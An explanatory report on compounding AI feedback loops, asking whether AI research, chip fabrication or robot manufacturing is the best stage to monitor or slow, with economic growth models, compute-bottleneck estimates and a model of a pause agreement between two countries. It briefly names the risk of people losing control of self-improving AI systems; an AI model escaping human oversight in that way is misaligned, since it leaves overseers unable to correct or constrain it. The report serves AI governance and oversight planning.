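# Where to monitor or slow a compounding AI feedback loop: AI research, chip fabrication or robot manufacturing

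## The three stages of the loop and what oversight of each would need

A feedback loop in artificial intelligence (AI) is a process in which better AI speeds up the work that produces still better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, but Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) includes it.

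Good's argument is about design, which is only part of the work. A new AI model also needs training, which takes time and a great many chips, and people have to build the factories that make those chips. The loop starts as soon as AI speeds up some part of the work, even if no machine yet outperforms everyone at everything. It can also die out if each improvement is harder to find than the one before.

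### A small loop at Google

One working example is Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent (a program that writes and tests code with little human help) that runs on the company's Gemini language models. Gemini proposes programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones go into the prompts for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, reports that the agent found a better way to break up a large matrix multiplication, one of the basic calculations in training a language model. That routine then ran 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so Gemini helped speed up its own training. The agent also devised a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, which adds usable capacity without making more chips.

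AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit on the chips themselves, and Google put the simplified circuit into a forthcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), the company's own AI chip. A year later, according to Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the agent had become a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described this as "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

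The link to chip plants is weaker. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its computational lithography several times over. These calculations predict how light will print a circuit pattern on silicon. Running them faster lets the company simulate larger pieces of advanced chips, which should help it develop a manufacturing process. If better processes and more plants then yield more chips, those chips go into data centres, where the next Gemini trains on them. Robots that could build a whole chip plant are still a projection.

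Cutting one per cent from a training run is not an intelligence explosion, but it does mean AI is helping to improve AI. The improvements take effect at different speeds. Google could use the faster routine in its next training run, while the improved circuit had no effect until the new chip was manufactured.

### AI research, chip fabrication, robot manufacturing

The loop has three stages. AI research is the research and engineering that improves AI software: training algorithms, data, code, and the adjustments developers make to a model after its main training. It runs on compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Chip fabrication covers designing those chips and making them in factories called fabs. Nvidia designs AI processors, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Robot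 manufacturing produces robots that could do the physical work of building more fabs and robots.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also divides this process into three loops, but with different boundaries. Its software loop is the AI research stage. It then separates a chip technology loop, in which AI designs better chips, from a chip production loop, in which AI and robots make more of them. That distinction is useful in an economic model, but for oversight the two loops belong together as the chip fabrication stage, because they involve the same firms, plants and machines, and an inspector at a fab would encounter both at once.

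Davidson and colleagues treat robots as labour inside chip production, where robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the fabs. Robots are worth treating as a separate stage because other companies make them in other factories, so anyone who wanted to watch or restrict them would have to look there. Robots can also build more robots, which is central to the argument in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. A company today can reinvest its profits in a factory twice the size, but it cannot manufacture the workers to staff it, so output does not double. If the company could manufacture robots that do the workers' jobs, output could double.

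These boundaries are drawn for convenience. Davidson and colleagues call their own choice of three loops "natural but somewhat arbitrary", and chip fabrication includes both fast and slow work. Fabs can start printing a new Nvidia design within weeks, but an improvement to ASML's machines has to wait until the new machines are built and installed. Data centres fall between two stages, because chips leave the fabrication stage there and become equipment for AI research.

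Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the software stage first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already have the data and know their own workflows. Chip design would take longer to automate, because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies and engineers have to test ideas in physical experiments. Building and running fabs would come last, because it needs capable robots as well as capable software.

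Automation of AI research is well under way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from the end of November 2026, describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Claude models wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's new code in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, from 1% in March to 26% in August. AI is weaker at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to devise a training technique as good as a human one that the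 models had never seen, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain.

### Monitoring and slowing

The worry about this loop is mostly about speed. Chan and colleagues describe three dangers: AI capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of the systems, and whoever is ahead could escape the checks that now bind companies and governments. They also expect a faster loop to bring medical cures and other benefits sooner, so slowing it would delay those benefits.

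In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing means limiting the speed of frontier development without necessarily stopping it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found the term vague and proposed a narrow reading. It suggested setting thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research and encouraging any company that crosses one to move staff and compute towards safety work or wider use of existing AI. Progress under this scheme might still be much faster than today.

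Oversight of the loop therefore involves two separate jobs. Monitoring means knowing whether AI progress has begun to accelerate and who is doing what. Slowing means changing the speed. Chan and colleagues urge policymakers to get visibility first and then develop ways to "steer and constrain" an explosion. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for chips, separating visibility from allocation (influencing who gets to build what) and enforcement (making people keep to the rules).

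US policy has included both monitoring and slowing. An executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, but it did not stop anyone from training one. The Biden administration also used export controls, which forbid companies to sell listed goods to certain foreign buyers or require them to get a licence first, to keep the most advanced AI chips, and advanced chipmaking machines, out of China. These controls can slow a developer even when nobody outside knows what it is training.

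A stage can suit monitoring but be nearly useless for slowing the loop, or the reverse, because monitoring needs a source of information and slowing needs something to withhold. A company's internal research records could show quite directly how much of the research AI is doing. Reading them would not give a government a way to slow the research, though, since any number of people can copy and use the same algorithm. Chips are easier to withhold because customs officers can stop a shipment, but even a perfect count of a company's chips would not show whether people or AI agents were running the experiments. Building a new fab takes years, which gives governments early warning, but halting construction would not affect the chips already in use elsewhere.

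Verification is a stricter form of monitoring that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping to agreed rules. Two countries that had agreed to slow down would want to confirm that neither had a secret training run, which is harder than detecting one that exists. Anthropic treats detectability as the lower standard and still considers it much more challenging for AI than for other technologies.

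### Six questions to ask of each stage

The answers to six questions largely settle how useful a stage is for monitoring, for slowing, or for both.

1. Can outsiders see the activity? Training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power, which is hard to hide. What goes on inside the building is another matter. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, point out that data centre operators can at least see how many chips a customer is using, when, and with how much internet traffic. A cluster that serves customers needs constant traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site. None of this would reveal that AI agents had taken over the research. Companies use their new systems internally first, so, as Chan and colleagues warn, a good deal of automation could happen without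 anyone outside noticing. At present the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the record of an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Better indicators are available in principle. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking, among other things, how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes on capital instead of labour.

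2. How few actors control it? A chokepoint is a step that the loop cannot easily do without and that few enough actors control for outsiders to watch or restrict it. Sastry and colleagues find several in the chip supply chain, including chip design, fabrication, and EUV lithography, which prints the patterns of the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Heim and colleagues add that a single company often dominates such a step. Fewer actors means fewer sites to watch and fewer parties to bring to an agreement. It matters where they are, too. Davidson and colleagues think an explosion in software alone would most likely happen in the United States. One that also needed better chips would draw in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed a huge industrial expansion could heavily involve China and the Gulf states.

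3. How long does it take? There are two clocks here. The feedback lag is the time between an improvement at one stage and the moment it helps to produce the next improvement. The lead time is how long it takes to get something, such as a machine or a fab, from order to use. Training a model takes months and building a fab takes years. Slow stages give more warning, which is good for monitoring. For slowing, the delay cuts both ways: a blocked project is hard to replace quickly, but the block may take years to be felt.

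4. How early in the loop does oversight bite? If AI research can accelerate on the chips that already exist, then a watch on robot factories would raise the alarm after the event, and a limit on robots would restrain a part of the loop that had not yet begun to matter. If software alone runs out of steam and further progress has to wait for more chips and more fabs, the later stages matter a great deal more. Which of these is the real situation is an empirical question, and the answer may change as the technology does.

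5. What can replace the thing under control? Better algorithms can stand in for chips. Heim and colleagues accept that rules about compute may weaken as developers need less of it to reach a given capability, and some powerful specialised systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 used. (Their reply is that the most capable models will still come from the few developers with the most compute, for as long as adding compute keeps paying off.) A buyer cut off from one supplier may also smuggle, or may build up a supplier at home. Replacement spoils monitoring as well as slowing, because a count of chips says less about capability once each chip goes further.

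6. Has anyone inspected anything like it before? A precedent shows that rivals have accepted a particular kind of intrusion, and it supplies working procedures to copy. Nuclear weapons offer some. Permissive action links are locks that keep a weapon unusable until several authorised people act together, and Heim and colleagues suggest a comparable shared switch for the riskiest training runs. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, as evidence that countries can verify limits on a complex technology. It adds that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that verification regimes of this kind took decades to build.

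## Economic models: how fast each stage feeds back and how much it adds

Most of the numbers on how long each stage takes come from Forethought, the Oxford research institute that published *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. For each of their three loops, Davidson and colleagues estimate the feedback lag, the chance that the loop alone could keep progress accelerating, and how far it could run before reaching physical limits. Two of the loops, chip technology and chip production, fall within the chip fabrication stage, and there are no separate figures for robot manufacturing.

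In software the main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. Developers can improve a finished model much faster, in some cases within a day. For chip technology the main delay is making as many new chips as already exist. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, and Davidson and colleagues use that as a rough guide to how fast the stock of chips doubles. New fabs take years to build. All of these delays might shrink as AI gets better at the work.

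### When a loop accelerates

A feedback loop does not always speed up growth. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain when it does with a simple case of reinvestment. Suppose 200 units of input produce 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output is reinvested as new input. That adds 2 units, so input grows by 1%. Once input has doubled to 400 units, 1% growth takes 4 new units, which requires 40 units of output. If output has reached 50, 5 units are reinvested, growth rises to 1.25%, and the next doubling comes sooner. If output is only 30, growth falls to 0.75%.

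Progress accelerates if doubling the input more than doubles the output. The number of times output doubles for each doubling of input is usually written *r*, so the threshold is an *r* of 1. Input means all the effort so far, and 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100 people. Human population growth is an old example of *r* above 1, because more people could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm it. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion.

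AI research turns research effort into better software. While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, who then work on the next improvement.

Even if *r* is below 1, handing the research to AI could make progress much faster for a while, and Davidson and colleagues would still call a big enough jump an intelligence explosion. The value of *r* determines whether progress keeps accelerating after the initial jump.

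### Software is close to the threshold

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimate that *r* for software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The most relevant data come from the research group Epoch AI, which compared research effort with efficiency gains in several fields. It found an *r* of about 1.4 for training image classifiers on the ImageNet dataset, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem solvers. None of these is a language model. Davidson and Houlden then used their judgement to adjust upwards, because better software makes models more capable as well as cheaper, and downwards for factors such as the limited compute available for experiments.

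Other estimates also fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, but their range for *r* today is 0.5 to 2. Chan and colleagues rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and only one of the three lies entirely above 1.

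Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. In their model, λ measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *A* is the quality of the software and AI does all the research, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*<sup>λ − β</sup>. That rate rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, which is the same condition as before (*r* > 1), since *r* = λ/β.

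Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate and assuming full automation and no other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 looks suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that λ is at most 1 in the standard growth model, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping *r* the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is still short compared with the time legislatures usually take to act.

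### Chips and robots are further above it

The historical record is more favourable for chip technology. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. Computing power therefore doubled about twenty times while investment doubled about four times.

Davidson and colleagues start from a similar figure, an *r* of about 5 for all the inputs to hardware research. They cut it to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of those inputs. They then double it to 6, because more computing power lets a developer both run more AI workers and train better ones, and lower it to 4 because the easy improvements run out. They also allow for a further reduction because some experts believe the current kind of chip is near its fundamental limits, but they still expect *r* to be "comfortably above 1". 80,000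 Hours starts from a lower figure, about 2.5. Multiplying that by the same 60% would give 1.5, still above 1.

The case for chip production rests more on reasoning than on data. Twice as many robots can build twice as much, which already gives an *r* of 1. If the robots also help to improve robot technology, *r* goes above 1. Scarce raw materials would lower *r*, although in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity. Similarly, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) conclude in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth for the whole economy once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. The argument for chips assumes that robots can do all the physical work.

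Davidson and colleagues put the chance that a loop accelerates by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the real chances are lower.

The loops also reinforce each other. As a simplification, their values of *r* add up, so software at 0.7 and chip technology at 0.6 would accelerate together although neither could alone. Davidson and colleagues give software and chip technology combined a 75% chance of accelerating, and all three loops combined a 90% chance. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerated would already be over 96%. The lower estimate of 90% makes sense because the loops could fail for a common reason, such as extra intelligence turning out to be little help in research.

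Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the feedback more formally in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They include several research sectors, where progress in one helps the others, and an economic loop, where higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in the other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

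A singularity here is a point at which the model's output becomes infinite. There is no reason to expect that to happen, so the singularity's date is better read as the date by which the model must have stopped describing the world. The 5% figure is more useful for oversight. Nearly all the automation in this simulation takes place in software, so a government that waited for chip companies to automate most of their research would probably act too late.

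### How far each loop could go

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much further each stage could raise effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. They give about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for software, 6 for chip technology and 5 for chip production. In their summary they give about 13 for software and don't explain the difference. In recent years, a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken three orders of magnitude, so software alone might have room for four more such jumps.

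The 12 orders of magnitude for software have two parts. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match top human experts will need 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, while a person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>. Matching human learning efficiency would therefore gain 5 orders of magnitude. The other 7 are a guess at how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency.

The hardware limits have a firmer basis in physics. Today's kind of chip could improve by about 2 orders of magnitude, and chips approaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy for ordinary irreversible computing, by about 6. The estimate of 5 orders of magnitude for chip production assumes energy captured on Earth. Capturing all of the sun's output from space would add another 9.

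Training times and Nvidia's revenue are measurements. The values of *r* for past research are estimates from real data, with wide margins of error. The chances of acceleration, the 60% share for human thinking and the 7 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are judgements. Davidson and colleagues call the chances and the growth limits "very rough". The order of the lags is much more certain than any of these figures, because building a fab takes longer than training a model.

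### What happens in six months

Suppose two countries agree to limit automated AI research and expansion of the chip supply. One breaks the agreement, and the other needs six months to detect the breach, confirm it and respond. The table shows how many rounds of each loop fit into those six months. It uses three years as a stand-in for the "years" that a new fab takes.

| Loop | Feedback lag | Rounds in six months | Chance of accelerating alone | Room for growth (orders of magnitude) |
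|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | 2 | 50% | 12 |
| Chip technology | About 12 months | One half | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | About 3 years (assumed) | One sixth | 80% | 5 |

A fab begun in breach of the agreement would still be under construction when the response came. Existing fabs might be producing new chips, but far too few to double the stock. In AI research, the violator could by then have trained a new model, used it to help design the next one, and trained that too. Counting only these two rounds understates the feedback, because developers can also improve each model between training runs.

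The length of training runs matters more the faster research is already going. At the current pace, six months of software progress makes training about 2.5 times as efficient. If progress were ten times as fast, the same six months would contain 13 doublings, a roughly 10,000-fold gain. That is a third of the doublings that Davidson and colleagues allow for software. To keep up that pace with three-month training runs, each new model would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the last. Otherwise, the runs would have to get much shorter or most of the gain would have to come from improving finished models.

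### Three ways it could go

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios, which they find "fairly plausible" without saying which is the most likely.

In the gradual scenario, better software and chip designs aren't enough to keep progress accelerating, so further acceleration has to wait until robots and new fabs are built. Progress begins at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and only later becomes extremely fast, with effective compute doubling in months or less. At least in the early years, governments could still be in time if they started monitoring fabs and robot factories after AI research had visibly changed.

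The bumpy scenario starts with a software explosion that slows after about three orders of magnitude, followed by slower growth through chips and fabs. On Chan and colleagues' figures, the initial burst would take about 17 or 18 months from full automation. The first five doublings would take 14 months and the last five only three and a half. An authority with a six-month response time could therefore have a large effect if it noticed the change early. If it noticed after a year, the burst would be nearly over by the time it acted. Controls on new fabs would come too late to affect the burst but could still slow the growth that followed.

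In the rapid scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months. The resulting AI then shortens the lags in chip design and fab construction, so those loops start fast as well. A plan that relies on fabs taking years to build, as they do today, would therefore be least reliable in this scenario, where it would matter most. Oversight would be sure to come in time only if it covered AI research and was already in place.

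According to 80,000 Hours, people from mathematics, physics and computer science tend to expect an explosion in software lasting 3 to 12 months, while economists more often expect chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years. Epoch AI's GATE model is an example of the slower view. It starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks, and under its default assumptions the economy doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after fifteen. Even on the slower view, there is little time to design an inspection regime from scratch.

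### Objections to the models

Ord mainly objects that the usual equations treat improvement as continuous, when it comes in rounds. He uses a toy model published by Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. It reaches infinity only because the time per round shrinks towards zero. If each round must take at least some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, however large the gain per round.

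Ord doubts that the lags can shrink that far. Rewriting the program that surrounds a model may take seconds, but the gains soon run out unless the model itself changes. Improving pretraining, the main phase of a model's training, takes months, and developing a successor to EUV lithography could take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI took over the research, then settle into a very fast exponential and finally level off.

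This weakens the most extreme forecasts, but most of the concern remains. Davidson and colleagues also expect the process to level off at physical limits, and Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would still produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

If Ord is right, monitoring is also harder. Growth can rise from 10% one month to 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue in that pattern forever without becoming infinite, so seeing it doesn't prove that a runaway has begun. Measuring *r* doesn't settle the question either, because returns that are weak now may strengthen later, or the reverse. Ord still counts an *r* above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

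Another group of objections concerns the historical data. Compute grew very quickly in the same years as software improved, so some of the gains that researchers credit to software may really have come from having more chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a lot in large training runs and rather little in small ones. Chan and colleagues accept that this would make the estimates of *r* too high for a period in which compute was fixed or growing slowly. They also give reasons why the estimates could be too low. Most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining, and a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Other errors could go either way. Ho and Whitfill, for instance, measure research effort by counting the authors of published papers, which misses contributions from neighbouring fields. (Whether scarce compute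 would stop the loop anyway, the question that Whitfill and Wu take up in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is still open.)

Extrapolation is also a problem, because economists have tested these models on growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. Some research problems have to be solved in order, so a million extra researchers can't work on the last step before someone finishes the first. I see nothing in the models that adequately accounts for this, since they allow unlimited labour to produce unlimited progress.

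Tasks that AI can't do might hold everything else back, since a research project moves only as fast as its slowest essential step. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply with a model in which such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow progress.

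It is also unclear how close AI research is to the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (METR, 2026) presents simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. Drawing on that paper, Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. A better estimate would require knowing how AI companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research.

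## Economic and game models: what happens when only one stage is slowed

A government may be able to slow only one stage of the loop, so it matters whether that would be enough. Limiting robots alone would let AI research and existing fabs run as before. The two cases left to model are limiting chips while research continues freely and pausing research while fabs keep producing chips.

### Chips limited, research free

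AI research needs labour (thinking done by people or AI systems) and compute to run experiments. If chip production stopped, better software could still supply more and more AI labour, but the number of chips available for experiments would stay about the same. Whether research could keep accelerating depends on how well labour can substitute for compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose compute becomes 10% cheaper relative to researchers. If AI companies respond by using about 20% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If they use about 5% more, σ is 0.5. If they don't change the mix, σ is zero, and the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. Inputs with σ above 1 are called substitutes, and those with σ below 1 are called complements.

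The usual formula for research effort *F* from compute *K* and labour *L* is *F* = (γ*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ and γ is the weight of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then can't exceed γ<sup>1/ρ</sup>*K*, however many AI researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a loop that runs on software alone. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies and *r* must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of *r* counts. If σ is below 1, the loop can accelerate only if research would also accelerate with a constant human staff and no help from AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

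Even the middle case puts *r* well below the threshold. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, the source of the estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, Ho and Whitfill also try giving compute a weight of two-thirds. That leaves a third of the return for labour and lowers *r* to roughly 0.4 to 0.6.

### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. For each year they estimated each company's headcount, wages, training compute, research compute and the rental price of its chips, which gave them 27 observations. They then looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

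The first specification uses raw compute and estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and estimates σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

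The two results conflict because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over the decade, and companies bought so much of it that wages became a smaller share of research spending, as happens when one input can replace the other. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If those experiments are what matters, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them even as they became more expensive, which suggests that hiring more researchers couldn't replace them.

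Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though the second specification is meant to measure the effect of that number. They warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate is sensitive to how they calculate compute prices. A different method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1.

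Later data cast more doubt on the ratio. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. This puts the ratio of experiments to training at nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three. A wrong ratio would not matter if it had been equally wrong every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the newer paper, which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive". It suggests that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

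### Why scarce compute might not stop the loop

Tom Davidson argued against the compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a few months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates. He was answering Epoch AI, which had borrowed a σ of about 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing. With equal weights on labour and compute, that figure limits research to about six times its present speed, even with unlimited AI researchers. Davidson replies that manufacturing is a poor guide. Factory studies typically compare situations in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, and an AI workforce would become smarter and faster as well as larger.

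Davidson's best argument is that more efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, and that better algorithms don't allow more of those, because the largest models grow more capable at the same rate. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't. Whitfill and Wu can't test this argument with their data, because they hold the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

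The disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed because researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales. AI researchers might also get better at extrapolating, which would ease the bottleneck without more chips.

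Davidson expects the shortage of compute to have little effect until AI labour exceeds human labour by several orders of magnitude. Allowing for that shortage, he puts the chance that software alone raises effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year at 10% to 40%. His preferred range for σ is about 0.83 to 1, and at the bottom of that range research could still become about 30 times as fast. The maximum speed depends heavily on the equal weights. Under Epoch's assumption about σ, giving compute a weight of two-thirds lowers it from about six times today's to less than three.

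*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also models AI progress with chips and human researchers held fixed. Sustained acceleration requires AI to improve fast enough in two ways. It has to become able to do more of the research tasks, or the tasks left to people limit the overall pace. It also has to do each task with less compute, or the same chips are spread over more and more tasks. Acceleration was sustained in 49% of simulations that drew each uncertain input from the published range, though Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model supports the view that AI labour could grow fast enough on a fixed stock of chips. But it leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so it doesn't help settle whether that labour could run enough experiments.

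Training could itself be a bottleneck, because many past improvements in algorithms, like the transformer, helped mainly in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by either *T* or the quality of the algorithms, whichever is smaller. With *T* fixed, better algorithms stop helping once their quality reaches *T*, and capability levels off at *T*<sup>2</sup>. A chip freeze would then slow AI progress sharply. But researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large runs because they expected more chips every year, and they might look for different ones if the supply stopped growing.

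### Installed chips keep working

Even if compute is a bottleneck, halting chip production only prevents growth. Companies would keep the chips they have, so computing capacity would stay nearly flat, falling only as chips fail. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, a two-year halt would leave capacity at about an eleventh of what it would otherwise have been.

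Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's existing compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. The simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which hold compute constant, suggest that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recent progress, and possibly more than ten times.

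Even if research were capped at six times its present speed, it would in the first year make as much software progress as six years at today's pace, before ideas became harder to find. Halting chip production would probably slow the loop, but only late and by an amount that nobody can yet predict. Under the more pessimistic estimates of σ, it would eventually make progress fade.

### Research paused, chip production running

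In the opposite case, countries agree to stop improving their AI models but keep building chips. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). His model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both agree to pause once AI can do machine learning engineering by itself. Compute doubles every six months, whether or not anyone is using it for research.

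In the model, the pace of research equals the productivity of the current AI multiplied by research compute raised to the power ε, the research elasticity. Gan sets ε at one half, so four times the compute gives twice the pace. During a 24-month pause, compute doubles four times, to 16 times its starting level. A country that then resumed research would advance about four times as fast as it could have at the start, even though its AI would be no more capable. After 36 months, it would have 64 times the compute and eight times the pace. If chip output had also been frozen, both figures would have stayed close to 1.

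A six-month doubling time is slightly shorter than the recent trend. Doubling every seven months gives about 11 times the compute after 24 months and 3.3 times the pace.

This matters because one country might cheat. If the follower secretly resumes research, it can learn from the leader's past work as well as from its own research. Learning from the leader slows as the gap closes, because there is less left to copy. At the start of the pause, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, although it is only six months behind. After 24 months of pause, it needs 5.74 months.

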